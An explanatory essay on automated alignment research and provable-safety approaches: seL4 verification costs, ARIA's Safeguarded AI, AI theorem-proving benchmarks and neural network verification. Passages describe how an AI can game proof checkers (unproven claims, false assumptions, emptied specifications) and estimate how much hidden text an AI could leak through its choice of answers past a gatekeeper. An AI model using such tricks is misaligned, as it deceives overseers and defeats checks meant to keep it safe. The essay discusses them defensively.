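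Safety work also has a deadline, and AI labour may bring it closer. *Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?* rates ten areas of research on how much automation should speed them up. Capabilities research averages 6.45 out of 10 and safety research 5.21. Much of the difference comes from feedback. The benefit of a more efficient training method can be measured at once, while a theory of alignment is very hard to check. The scores combine the author's judgement after about a week's work with ratings from three chatbots, so the exact numbers deserve little weight. The point about feedback is stronger, and it suggests that AI help will come late to the part of safety research that most needs it.

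In *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (Windows on Theory, 2025), a Harvard faculty member argues that AI will already be part of high-stakes systems by the time a superhuman safety researcher exists. He therefore doubts that there will be a convenient interval for using AI systems as researchers before powerful AI is everywhere. Discoveries also have to be put into practice. Better ways of finding software flaws would be little use without a system for distributing signed updates, and many organisations still used MD5, a method for checking that files are unaltered, in 2020, although its weaknesses were known in 1996. He would spend a fixed and sufficiently high share of compute on safety throughout.

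The most serious objection is that more labour may not supply what is missing. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) that alignment research is full of tasks where human judgement is systematically wrong. Developers cannot safely release a dangerous system to see whether it misbehaves, so they must infer its behaviour from tests. AI systems trained to win human approval will tend to make the mistakes that reviewers miss, even if they aren't trying to deceive anyone.

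A large amount of AI-written evidence could also look stronger than it is. Suppose each of ten experiments has a 20% chance of wrongly clearing a dangerous system. If the errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is about one in ten million. But if all ten rely on the same assumption, and all are wrong when it is false, a 5% chance that it is false means at least a 5% chance that all ten are wrong. A thousand more experiments with the same assumption would not bring that chance below 5%. Bowkis and colleagues think AI research is especially prone to this problem because copies of a model share their training.

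The post contrasts the additive model with a multiplicative one, in which people direct and judge AI researchers. The value of AI labour then depends on how well its supervisors understand the subject, and doubling their understanding doubles the output of every AI researcher they supervise. A reply argues that supervisors will not be the bottleneck for long, and that better methods of overseeing AI will help more because everyone can use them. Either way, work on judging AI research has to come before anyone relies on that research. Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* treats handing over virtually all the work as a main strategy, but its central question is how to make AI reliable on open-ended tasks that are extremely hard to check.

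Carlsmith observes that empirical alignment work is easier to evaluate than conceptual work. Engineering-heavy experiments with a clear score are therefore the best candidates for delay. International agreements are among the worst candidates. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) warns that whoever first reaches resources in space could keep a lasting advantage, and that agreements would have to be in place well beforehand. If AI produced an excellent treaty only after one country had taken the lead, that country would no longer have a reason to sign it.

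*We should try to automate AI safety work asap*, by a member of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, argues for starting now, even though it predicts that AI systems as good as top human researchers will make almost all of today's preparation obsolete. The author wants a head start of months or years so that each model can help make its successor safe. He recommends writing well-defined research proposals and developing measures of progress that are hard to game. Like ImageNet, these can be used with a better model as soon as it appears, while prompts designed around the weaknesses of one year's models are closer to a hand-built detector.

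## Why would provable safety depend on machine theorem proving, and how fast is that improving?

A formal proof is easier to check than most alignment research. It is written in a logical language so exact that a computer can check every step, which means a reader who trusts the checker need not trust the author. Several researchers want to use such proofs to keep powerful AI systems safe. Their proposal, known as provable safety or guaranteed safe AI, needs far more proofs than people could write, so it may not be practical until machines can produce them easily.

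### What a formal proof guarantees

In *A benchmark for vericoding*, Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) ask language models to write thousands of small programs, including one that adds two numbers given as lists of binary digits. The specification, a precise statement of what the program must do, requires that if both inputs contain only 0s and 1s, the output also does and represents their sum. For inputs of 64 digits there are 2^128 possible pairs, far too many to test. A proof can cover every length, usually by induction, which means showing that the program is right for empty lists, and that if it is right for lists of one length, it is also right for lists one digit longer.

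People write such proofs in a proof assistant, like Lean or Isabelle. They give commands, called tactics, that simplify a goal, split it into cases or apply an already proved theorem. A small trusted core inside the proof assistant accepts a step only if it follows from a short list of logical rules, whether the step came from an expert or from a language model that often produces false statements.

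Dafny and Verus, two tools for checking programs, hide most of these steps. They turn a program and its specification into logical formulas and pass them to an SMT solver, which is related to the SAT solvers described earlier and searches for the proof automatically. The programmer helps with hints such as loop invariants, which are statements that stay true on every pass through a loop.

An AI system can still try to cheat a proof checker. Lean has a command that accepts a claim without proof, and a Dafny program can assume a false statement, which makes anything provable. Bursuc and colleagues wrote checks to reject both tricks. They also stopped models from editing the specification, since a model could otherwise empty it and satisfy it with a program that does nothing.

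### A world model, a specification and a verifier

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, propose building advanced AI so that it provably satisfies requirements that people specify. They note that an AI's calculations endanger people only when they lead to harmful actions. People therefore don't have to understand the AI and can instead define which actions are allowed and require it to supply a proof that each action it recommends is safe. Tegmark and Omohundro expect this to become increasingly routine because AI is making it easier to prove theorems and to study the inner workings of neural networks. They also call their plan the only path that guarantees safe control, a much stronger claim that doesn't follow from the rest.

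Dalrymple and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, give a more general definition. An AI system is guaranteed safe if it comes with a quantitative guarantee built from these parts:

- A world model is a mathematical description of the environment. It should include every future effect of the system that matters to the specification and, where feasible, err on the side of including too many.
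- A safety specification states a property that the system must have.
- A verifier provides the guarantee that the system meets the specification in the world model. The guarantee may be a formal proof or something weaker, such as a bound on a probability.

For an AI that runs a power grid, the world model might describe how generators and power lines respond to changes in demand, and the specification might limit the risk of a blackout. In its simplest form the guarantee is then

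P(blackout, given the world model and the AI's actions) ≤ ε

where ε is the risk that people have agreed to accept. The world model can leave out whatever has no bearing on blackouts. Whether anyone could write an adequate world model or specification for a general-purpose AI is a separate question, and a hard one.

For physical systems, the proof can be a certificate such as a Lyapunov function, which assigns each state of the system a number that can never rise over time. If all the dangerous states have higher numbers than the starting state, the system can never reach them. Checking that the number never rises is much easier than finding such a function, so a neural network can search for one and a small, trusted program can check it.

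### What the seL4 kernel cost

The best evidence that proof labour was the bottleneck comes from seL4, a microkernel (the small core of an operating system that controls access to memory and hardware). In 2009, a team in Australia finished proving in Isabelle that the kernel's C code meets an abstract specification, assuming that the compiler and hardware work correctly.

| Part of the project | Size | Work |
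|---|---|---|
| Prototype and C code | 8,700 lines of C, of which 7,500 verified | 2.2 person-years |
| Abstract specification | 4,900 lines of Isabelle | 4 person-months |
| Proof, including tools and libraries | 200,000 lines of Isabelle | About 20 person-years |

Later accounts give different figures. Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind seL4, puts the whole project at about 25 person-years, including design and documentation. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification*, give the same 20 person-years for the proof but put its length at more than 100,000 lines, probably because they leave out some of the supporting libraries. On any count, the proof took about nine times as much work as writing the kernel.

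The team spent 9 of the 20 person-years on general tools and estimated that a similar kernel would need only 6 person-years of proof. Student projects and an early port had already revealed 16 defects in the C code, and the proof revealed another 144.

Larger systems are harder to verify than these figures suggest. Ammann notes in *Safeguarded AI* that proof effort has historically scaled poorly with system size. This is partly because the seL4 team had to prove more than 150 invariants, properties that every operation of the kernel must preserve. Doubling both the operations and the invariants quadruples the number of combinations to check. Changes take a lot of proof work for the same reason. One new feature that altered less than 5% of the code took about a person-year to re-verify, or 17% of the original proof effort.

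Even if effort grew only in proportion to size, verifying ten million lines of code would take 8,000 person-years at the team's lower estimate. Tegmark and Omohundro's plan could need even more labour, because it would keep requiring new proofs. The seL4 proof grew by about 45 lines per person per working day. At that rate, if an AI system took 1,000 risky actions a day and each needed a 100-line proof, keeping up would take about 2,200 full-time proof engineers.

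Seventeen years later, Heiser (2026), one of the kernel's creators, calls the breadth and depth of seL4's verification "still unrivalled". Proofcraft, a company that maintains the proofs, told the seL4 Summit (2026) that it had only recently extended the security proofs to 64-bit Arm processors. Formal methods have also spread slowly for reasons other than labour. In a keynote at the same meeting, Martin Dehnel-Wild of the software company Kry10 blamed a history of over-promising, tools that are painful to use and researchers who stay in the laboratory. The organisers of a panel on certification described a deadlock in which investors wait for a market, the market depends on regulators requiring formal verification, and regulators wait for the tools to mature. Proofs that need less labour would help with some of these problems, but probably not all of them.

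### ARIA changes its plan

*Safeguarded AI*, funded by Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), is the largest public programme in this area covered here. It has a budget of £59 million and runs from mid-2024 to late 2027. Dalrymple, its first director, wanted to show that advanced AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees, for example in energy grids or supply chains. He hoped this would build international agreement that powerful AI should act only through a "gatekeeper" that checks each guarantee.

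ARIA had also set aside £18 million for a non-profit organisation to develop the necessary machine learning, but it cancelled that plan in November 2025 and redirected the money to software tools. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that several successive frontier models had exceeded his expectations, so he now expected many of the capabilities to arrive "by default". He also thought ARIA would more likely than not have rejected every applicant anyway.

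Dalrymple has since become a technical adviser, and Nora Ammann now directs the programme. Her May 2026 thesis describes a toolkit that would let many AI agents write and check proofs in parallel, including a database that accepts a new entry only with a valid proof. ARIA dropped a planned second round of grid and supply-chain projects and is funding eight cybersecurity projects, ranging from containing AI agents to protecting code on Android phones.

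In effect, ARIA applied the previous section's reasoning about waiting. It stopped funding an input that it expected others to make cheap, and moved the money to tools that should be more useful once that happens. That seems sensible, although Dalrymple based the decision more on general measures of AI progress, such as those from the evaluation group METR, than on measurements of theorem proving.

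The rest of the change is less encouraging for provable safety. Ammann says timely international agreement on a gatekeeper has become less likely. ARIA also says events have disproved its hypothesis that high-risk AI might not be made openly available. The programme should still produce good evidence on whether AI can make verified software cheap, but much less on whether a general-purpose AI could work behind a gatekeeper.

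### From olympiad problems to research mathematics

Mathematics is a natural place for AI to learn to prove things because a proof assistant such as Lean can immediately check whether each attempt is valid. Compute can therefore substitute for the kind of human labels that AlexNet needed.

Google DeepMind's AlphaProof tries proof steps, sees which ones Lean accepts and learns from the results. It trained on millions of problems that a program had translated into Lean, according to a November 2025 paper in *Nature*. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, AlphaProof solved three problems and its companion AlphaGeometry solved a fourth. The proofs took days of computation, while students get nine hours.

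| Date | Who or what | Result | Formal proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry | 4 of 6 olympiad problems | Yes |
| July 2025 | Experimental OpenAI model | 5 of 6 olympiad problems | No, ordinary language |
| August 2025 | Seed-Prover, with a geometry program for the olympiad | 5 of 6 olympiad problems and 99.6% of miniF2F | Yes |
| July 2026 | Kaliszyk, with ChatGPT 5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 | 39 sections of topology | Yes |
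| October 2026 | Unreleased OpenAI model | 722 research manuscripts | In part |

MiniF2F is a collection of school and competition problems written in formal languages. Bursuc and colleagues report that the best score on it rose from 50% in mid-2024 to Seed-Prover's 99.6% in August 2025. Seed-Prover also solved more than half of PutnamBench, a harder set based on a university contest.

OpenAI's 2025 olympiad model wrote its solutions in ordinary language. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims a breakthrough in LLM reasoning on complex math problems* (2025), former medallists graded them. Human grading works for six problems, but it would not work for a gatekeeper that has to check thousands of proofs a day. So progress in mathematical reasoning helps provable safety only as far as a person or program can turn the reasoning into formal proof.

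Kaliszyk (2026), in *Formal Proof with LLMs*, describes a larger experiment of this kind. ChatGPT 5.2 wrote a formal outline of 39 sections of topology, and Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on it. In 19 active days they produced 78,277 lines of Isabelle with 693 proved statements. That is about 4,100 lines a day, or 90 times the daily output of one person on the seL4 proof. This comparison overstates the models' advantage, because the topology was already written out, Isabelle already had libraries for the subject, and the models used about ten lines of Isabelle for each line of the source. The seL4 team had to work out what to prove as well as how to prove it.

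On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts from a model it hasn't released. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that they form 372 families of related results and came from about 4,000 problems. The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model*, citing Scientific American, reports that a single agent answering a single prompt produced nearly all of them.

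The average result took the equivalent of three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, OpenAI's most intensive public service, not counting failures. If each of the 4,000 problems took three hours, OpenAI used about 32 hours of this computing for each of the 372 families. That is still very little computing for research mathematics, if the results are right.

Independent checking has barely begun. The claims include a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a well-known open problem in computer science. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the panel of mathematicians that advised OpenAI on the release has not endorsed the findings. According to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026), OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day because of a sign error in a proof, and revised fourteen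 others.

Techno-Science reports that about 42% of the main results have a proof in Lean. Those results matter here because a proof checker catches the kind of error that led to the withdrawals. A reader still has to confirm that each formal statement matches the manuscript's claim. Mathematicians have to check the other 58% themselves, which is a lot of reading across 722 manuscripts.

### Proving that programs are correct

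A safety proof for an AI system or its gatekeeper would look more like the seL4 proof than like an olympiad solution. Bursuc and colleagues have made the broadest measurement of how well AI does this kind of work. They coined "vericoding" for writing a program and a proof of its correctness from a formal specification, in contrast to "vibe coding" from a loose description. Their benchmark has 12,504 specifications in Dafny, Verus and Lean, and they ran nine ordinary language models on most of those that passed their quality checks. Each model normally had five attempts and saw the checker's error messages between attempts.

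| Share of tasks solved, September 2025 | Dafny | Verus | Lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| By at least one of nine models | 82.2% | 44.3% | 26.8% |
| By the best single model | 67.5% | 30.9% | 17.9% |
| Tasks from Verina, by at least one model | 87.3% | 46.8% | 25.4% |
| Tasks from HumanEval, by at least one model | 93.2% | 26.1% | 8.1% |

Verina is a set of 189 programming tasks written for Lean. CLEVER is a Lean version of HumanEval, a set of Python exercises, with specifications carefully written to avoid giving away the program. On translated versions of much the same Verina tasks, the models succeeded more than three times as often in Dafny as in Lean. Bursuc and colleagues suggest that models have learned Lean mostly from mathematics. Lean authors also have to supply steps that Dafny's solver finds automatically, and people writing Lean check the proof state constantly, while the models saw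 it only five times.

The usual headline figures combine all nine models, so they describe up to 45 attempts at each task. The best single model's score is closer to what a programmer with one subscription would have seen. The tasks are also small, usually with solutions under 100 lines, and success fell as the solutions grew longer. When Bursuc and colleagues read a sample of the successful answers, they judged about 9% of the specifications too weak and another 15% badly translated. In such cases the proof was valid, but it proved something other than what the task intended. (Tegmark is a co-author, so the benchmark comes partly from people who want provable safety to work. They were fairly open about its flaws.)

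DafnyBench gives a rough idea of the trend. In its 782 tasks, the program already exists and the AI has to add the hints that the solver needs. Bursuc and colleagues report that success rose from 68% in June 2024 to 96% a little over a year later. But the 68% is for one model, Claude 3 Opus, while the 96% combines the results of all the models. The best single model, Claude Opus 4.1, reached 89%.

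He and his colleagues tested machine proving on seL4 itself. They trained small language models, with 1.7 or 7 billion parameters, on the kernel's existing proofs. Given the current state of a proof, the model suggests several next steps. If Isabelle rejects a step, a program tries to repair it, for example by changing the tactic but keeping the theorems it mentions. Other tools look for counterexamples so that the search can abandon false goals. The search continues from whichever state the model rates most promising, and if it gets stuck, Isabelle's own automatic prover tries to finish the proof.

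This system proved up to 77.6% of the test theorems. An earlier system called FVEL, which also trained models of 7 and 8 billion parameters on seL4 proofs, proved 88 of 1,077, or about 8%. Since the newer models were no larger, most of the gain probably came from the search and the repair tools. Machine proving was therefore limited partly by its methods, though the search also uses more compute than a single attempt.

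He and colleagues also report that working with the system cut experts' proof-writing effort by 71.1% on average, making the writing about 3.5 times as fast. The same cut would save nearly 8 of the 11 person-years that the team spent on proofs specific to seL4. The real saving on a new kernel would be smaller, because the system received theorem statements that people had already got right. In the original project, about 80% of the work on the first, larger stage of the proof went into establishing the invariants, and the team often had to revise the kernel's design and specification along the way.

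Fewer reports cover how AI does on a whole verification project. In *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It*, a researcher at Galois, a formal verification company, found that Claude Code could complete many complex proof steps in Lean independently, but still needed him as a "project manager" to guide the work as a whole. He was surprised that it did so well, and thinks it suggests that people without his training will be able to use these tools. Newer tests are meant to be closer to such work. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, a 2026 thesis, uses Dalek Bench, in which a model has to complete or repair Lean proofs inside an existing code base.

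### Is there a doubling time?

These series are too short to give a doubling time, and most are percentages, which can't keep doubling. A fairer measure is how quickly the failure rate halves. On miniF2F, failures fell from 50% to 0.4% in a little over a year, halving about every two months. On DafnyBench, the best single model's failures fell from 32% to 11% in about 15 months, halving about every ten months. Each estimate rests on only two points, so it can't show whether the rate of improvement is steady. MiniF2F is now too easy to show further progress.

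A useful time series would track something without a ceiling, such as the number of lines of code an expert can verify in a month with AI help, or the largest program an AI can verify alone. Researchers would have to measure it the same way every year. The hours needed to extend seL4's proofs to each new processor might work, if the people doing it recorded them. METR's measurements of how long a task AI can complete have enough data points to show a trend, but they cover software work in general, not proofs.

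Data on the resources needed for proofs are just as patchy. OpenAI's figure of three hours per result is for mathematics, and most of those results have no formal proof yet. Bursuc and colleagues limit the number of attempts, so their results show that a few attempts are often enough in Dafny, but not how much work it would take to prove something the size of seL4.

Results in contest mathematics have so far been a poor predictor of performance on programming tasks. Seed-Prover's near-perfect score on miniF2F came out a month before Bursuc and colleagues found that nine models together could solve only 27% of programming tasks in Lean. The comparison is not quite fair, because Seed-Prover is specialised and the nine were general models with five attempts each. But skill doesn't transfer reliably even between proof languages. GPT-5 mini came second of the nine models in Dafny, slightly ahead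 of the full GPT-5, but fifth in Lean, with less than a third of GPT-5's score.

He and colleagues explain how proving theorems about software differs from solving contest problems, which are short and self-contained. A theorem about seL4 depends on thousands of others that exist nowhere else, and models have only about 20,000 seL4 theorems to learn from. The proofs are also lists of commands whose effects are visible only inside Isabelle, so a model learns little from reading them. When He and colleagues gave GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro a seL4 theorem that an expert had proved in three steps, both identified the project but cited theorems that don't exist, and they failed even after several rounds of corrections. This test covered only one theorem, and both laboratories have since released stronger models.

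Formalising a textbook may be a better test of a machine's ability to verify software than solving contest problems. Like a kernel proof, it consists of hundreds of statements that depend on one another, and one wrong definition near the beginning can spoil everything after it. Kaliszyk's experiment had 182 definitions, and he lists keeping such long runs stable among its main challenges.

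## Would cheap proofs be enough to make AI provably safe?

Free proofs would have saved the seL4 team about 20 of its 22.5 person-years. Writing the code and the abstract specification took the rest. The reasoning behind Amdahl's law applies here too, so the most that free proofs can do for a project is

maximum speed-up = 1 / s

where s is the share of the work that is not proof. For seL4, s was about 11%, which allows a ninefold speed-up. If describing the world and defining harm take up 90% of the work on an AI system, free proofs would make the project only 1.1 times as fast. Advocates and critics of provable safety disagree largely about which of these two cases is more typical.

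### Harm in the physical world

Nora Ammann answered the main objections in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025), before she took over ARIA's programme. She considered the critiques by Andrew Dickson and Zac Hatfield-Dodds the most substantial.

Dickson argued in 2024 that a proof is about symbols, so it covers the physical world only as well as the symbols describe it. One of his examples is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Its engineers used a formal tool to check part of the landing computer's design for every legal input, but their proof didn't cover short circuits or the landing. Dickson cites an analysis that attributes about 20% of the risk in Mars missions to software. About half of Mars missions have failed, so perfect software would cut the failure rate only to about 40%.

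Dickson thinks biology is much harder. Tegmark and Omohundro suggested DNA synthesis machines that won't run without a proof of safety, but Dickson says that predicting exactly what a new virus will do to a person requires simulating the whole body. One of the most advanced simulations of 2022 covered 20 minutes in the life of a single, very simple cell.

Ammann's answer is that a world model has to be sound but need not be exact. A model that says a temperature will stay below 50 degrees can be true without giving the temperature, and that is all the proof needs if anything below 50 is safe. Specialists call such a model a sound overapproximation. Let R be everything the real system can do, M everything the model allows and S everything that is safe. Then

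if R ⊆ M and M ⊆ S, then R ⊆ S

where ⊆ means "lies entirely within". A computer can check a proof that M lies within S. Whether R lies within M is a claim about the world, and only science and observation can support it.

For viruses, Ammann proposes comparing every protein that a virus's genes encode with every protein on the surface of human cells. A virus would pass only if no pair could let it into a cell. This is a good answer to the demand for a simulation because it needs no simulated body. However, it would also block some useful gene therapies, and Ammann says the wider defence she would build on it is too hard for present technology. The proof would also cover only the route into the body that somebody had thought to model, and Dickson mentions another, in which someone inserts a harmful sequence directly into a cell's DNA.

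Steve Omohundro, Tegmark's co-author, suggested a simpler specification in a comment on Ammann's reply. A biosafety board would keep a list of permitted sequences, and the machine would provably make nothing else. Proofs that are easy to produce would help a great deal with this design, because "the sequence is on the list" is easy to state. The board would still have to make the difficult judgement of which sequences to permit, without a proof.

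Ammann also relies on defences that work while the system is running. A monitor compares observations with the model's predictions, and if they diverge, a more cautious controller takes over. In one such design, an advanced AI runs the system with a simple controller as backup. The proof has to show only that, over the next couple of steps, the system will stay in a region from which the backup can recover it. If the next check fails, the backup takes control. This replaces one proof covering years with many proofs covering short periods, which suits a power grid but not harm that nobody can reverse, such as the release of a virus.

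### Harm to people's judgement

Ammann accepts that the approach suits some subjects much better than others. She recommends it for electrical grids and supply chains, whose dynamics scientists understand well, but not for chatbots, because she thinks natural language is too open for a formal definition of safety. It is also a poor fit where the outcome depends on what particular people do.

That is a large concession, because some of the AI systems she wants to contain might be able to exploit human psychology. One commenter asked her how anyone would write a sound overapproximation of human psychology. Another, discussing *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* on the Alignment Forum, expected a good enough specification to be about as hard to find as a full account of human values.

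Ammann's defence is to give the AI almost no choice about what people read. The AI must prove that its solution is correct and also that it is the only correct one. It can then either give that answer or decline, which conveys at most one bit of information. More generally,

bits per answer ≤ log₂(n + 1)

where n is the number of acceptable answers and the extra one stands for declining. With a million acceptable plans for a power grid, each answer could carry about 20 bits. A thousand answers could carry 20,000 bits, roughly a page of hidden text. Uniqueness would close this channel, but planning problems often have many solutions of nearly equal quality. Developers would have to add a rule that picks one of them, and the AI would have to prove that it had followed the rule.

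In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds (2024) said he liked formal verification but had seen many papers that substantially over-claim. A commenter on Ammann's reply, who had attended the workshop where researchers drafted *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, objected more sharply that advocates talk about closed, well-understood domains when discussing feasibility but about near-future general AI when discussing importance.

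The complaint is fair against Tegmark and Omohundro, who called their plan the only path. It also partly applies to *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, whose abstract stresses systems with a high degree of autonomy and general intelligence. It is less fair against Ammann, who says outright that her approach is no panacea. Similarly, Agustín Martínez Suñe replied to Dickson that the specification may set a probability of harm, so the approach doesn't have to promise a failure rate of zero.

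The commenter also called the proposal "vaporware" and asked for a demonstration. Another commenter replied that the framework was less than a year old. ARIA has since dropped its planned second round of grid and supply-chain projects, which would have been a natural place for a demonstration.

### Can AI write the specifications too?

If AI also made specifications and world models easier to write, s would shrink and easier proof-writing would matter more. In 2025, Ammann cited WorldCoder as evidence that this could happen. In that system, a language model writes a world model as a program and corrects it against what it observes. She expected assistants for formal modelling to develop much as programming assistants had. WorldCoder worked in simple, game-like settings, where a short program can capture all the rules, so it is only weak evidence about hospitals or supply chains.

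Ammann points out in a 2026 thesis for ARIA that as machines take over proof, trust rests increasingly on the specifications and assumptions, which people have to audit carefully. ARIA is funding tools to turn informal intentions into formal statements and to show users edge cases and hidden assumptions. These are still aims, and measuring how much expert time such tools save would give much better evidence. There is some reason for caution, because Bursuc and colleagues judged roughly a quarter of the specifications they sampled to be too weak or badly translated, and those were for short programs.

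Ammann doesn't want AI to take over the modelling fully, because its mistakes, or its own aims if it has any, could then enter the model unnoticed. So people will have to read what it writes. At 100 lines an hour, an expert would need 49 hours to review the 4,900 lines of seL4's abstract specification, even if the proofs took no time. Some of the choices are also political, such as what risk of a blackout is acceptable, and Ammann lists finding out what the affected people would accept as an open problem.

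### Proofs about the network itself

Instead of modelling the world, researchers can try to prove something about a trained network. A common example is robustness, the property that small changes to an input never change the answer. For an image x₀ and a small number ε, the claim is

answer(x) = answer(x₀) for every x in which no pixel differs from x₀ by more than ε

This is a precise specification, but it doesn't say whether the answer was right in the first place.

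Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, showed why it is hard to prove that a neural network has a given property. A ReLU neuron either passes its input on unchanged (on) or outputs zero (off). If a verifier knows which neurons are on, the network reduces to linear arithmetic, but n neurons have 2ⁿ combinations of on and off. The aircraft collision-avoidance networks studied in the paper had 300 neurons, which gives about 10⁹⁰ combinations. Katz and colleagues proved that checking even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete, which means that the worst-case running time of every known method grows faster than any polynomial in the size of the network.

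In practice they did much better than the worst case. Their program, Reluplex, handles a neuron's two cases separately only when it has to, and it could ignore many of the neurons. It proved, for example, that a network never reports a clear path when another aircraft is close and on a collision course. The networks it verified were about ten times as large as any that earlier methods had verified.

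Better theorem provers would not remove the worst case, because they can't find a short proof where none exists. Anyone can confirm a violation by running the network on the input that causes it. To prove that no violation exists, a verifier must cover every input, and most computer scientists believe that some true claims of this type have no short proofs.

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes the problems and results of an annual competition whose networks show the scale of recent work.

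| Network in the 2026 competition | Weights | What the tools try to prove |
|---|---|---|
| Controllers for a simulated drone | 275 | The controller keeps the drone stable |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | The advice is right for whole ranges of flight data |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | The label survives a change of 1/255 in every pixel |
| Tiny ImageNet classifier | 3.6 million | The label survives small changes to the image |
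| VGGNet-16 | 138 million | The label survives changes to between one and all 150,528 input values |

The tools can't necessarily verify a network just because it is included in the competition. The best tool, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, or 94%. It proved 1,982 properties and found violations of the other 1,182. But the problem-setters had often simplified the networks first to make them manageable. They cut the two vision transformers down to two or three layers and replaced a standard component. A model with a trillion weights is about 13 million times as large as the bigger of these transformers, or nearly 24 doublings.

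A network's size can also affect whether a proof is found in time. One group trained image classifiers to be easy to verify and gave α,β-CROWN 1,000 seconds for each property. On one task, a wider network raised accuracy from 83.5% to 85.4%, but the share of images with a proven answer fell from 66.0% to 60.3%, and the share that ran out of time rose from 6.6% to 14.3%. On a harder version of the task, widening the network made little difference to the share of timeouts.

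The competition has grown. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) reported 8 teams and 16 main benchmarks in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, and a year later there were 13 tools and 24 main benchmarks. Participants vote on which benchmarks to include, so this growth is a better measure of interest than of ability. The entry most relevant to cheap AI labour is Vibecheck, which its makers wrote in two months using Claude Code. It came second, within 3% of the winner's score. AI can therefore already produce a strong verifier, though this one combines mostly known methods and has the same worst case.

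### Shorter proofs through understanding

The leading verifiers track the range of values each neuron can take. Suppose two neurons always produce the same number, somewhere between 0 and 1, and a third subtracts one from the other. The result is always 0, but a verifier that tracks only the ranges calculates that it could be anything from −1 to 1. This overestimate grows from layer to layer. Verifiers reduce it by splitting the inputs into smaller cases, which takes more compute.

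Understanding how the network works could reduce the slack with less computation. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) tested this on tiny transformers that pick the largest of several numbers. With four numbers and 64 possible values for each, a brute-force proof of the network's accuracy requires running it on all of the about 17 million possible inputs. The researchers worked out how the weights find the largest number and used that explanation to prove a minimum accuracy with less computation. According to *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), more faithful explanations gave shorter proofs and tighter bounds.

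The method ran into a serious obstacle even on these networks, which had a single layer and lacked some standard parts. An explanation never accounts for every detail of the weights. A proof has to assume the worst about the details left out, and these worst cases add up until the guaranteed accuracy is too low to be useful. The paper suggests estimating the typical case instead, but the result would no longer be a proof.

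Tegmark describes a way round the problem in his talk *Provably Safe AI*. His group started with a network that had learned to add numbers. A program analyzed the network, wrote Python code for the same algorithm, and proved in Dafny that the code adds any numbers correctly. The user can then run the code and discard the network. This works when a short program can do the job, but language models became useful largely because nobody could write such a program for conversation.

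Ammann and Omohundro largely accept the objection. Ammann agrees that people can't reason formally about the weights of large models, and says her guarantees concern the world model. Omohundro relies on the gatekeeper. This makes the size of the network irrelevant, but the guarantee then depends entirely on the specification and the world model.

### Errors at the edge of a proof

The gatekeeper also has to be right. In the 2026 competition, eight of the 13 tools gave at least one wrong answer or claimed a violation without a valid example. Agate, an early prototype, gave 955 such answers, and its developer blamed a last-minute bug for the invalid examples. NeuralSAT, which came fourth, gave 94, and α,β-CROWN gave one. Some errors probably went unnoticed, because the organisers usually don't know the right answer and look for disagreements between tools instead. A few benchmarks include known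 answers or hidden violations to catch mistakes.

These verifiers are large programs, and when one reports that a property holds, people mostly have to trust it. A proof that a small, separate checker could confirm would remove most of the risk that the verifier is wrong. Ladner and colleagues describe requiring such proofs as a longer-term goal.

Even with a perfect checker, a proof may not hold for the running program, because many verifiers reason about exact numbers while computers round. If a verifier proves that the right label scores 0.00001 higher than its rival, but rounding shifts the scores by 0.0001, the program can still choose the wrong label. Earlier verification competitions allowed a small tolerance when checking violations, so one tool could prove a property, another could find a violation of it, and both could count as correct. The 2026 rules no longer relax the conditions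 on the input, but the organisers say borderline cases will still depend on details of how the computer runs the network.

Proofs about ordinary software also rest on assumptions. The seL4 proof, for example, assumed that the compiler and hardware were correct. Still, the results have been encouraging. In a programme run by DARPA, the American defence research agency, systems with verified components such as seL4 withstood sustained attempts to break in, including on a helicopter that carries a crew.

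Dickson adds that a buyer can't easily tell whether a machine is the one the proof describes. Ammann would use cryptography to tie a proof to a particular system, but agrees that people would also have to trust that nobody had tampered with the hardware. This matters more for AI than for most software. Omohundro argues that powerful AI systems are likely to find every weakness in unproven systems, which is a good reason to want proofs. But the same systems would also search for weaknesses in the proof's assumptions.

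### Comparison with neural networks before 2012

Provable safety resembles neural networks before 2012 in some respects, but the case for it is weaker on most of the points that would have justified confidence in neural networks.

| Point of comparison | Neural networks before 2012 | Provable safety in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Input growing for outside reasons | Gamers paid for better graphics cards | AI companies improve theorem proving for their own purposes |
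| Measured response curve | Error on digits fell as networks grew | Rising success on small programs; no curve for the safety of a whole AI system |
| Existence proof | The brain learns with a network of simple units | seL4 for software; none for a general-purpose AI |
| Missing ideas | Training methods such as ReLU and dropout, mostly small changes | Specifications of harm to people, and sound models of open settings |
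| Rivals using the same input | Support vector machines gained little from ImageNet | Testing and bug-finding also gain from cheap AI labour |

The first row is the strongest similarity. ARIA now counts on AI companies for theorem proving, much as Krizhevsky's team could count on Nvidia.

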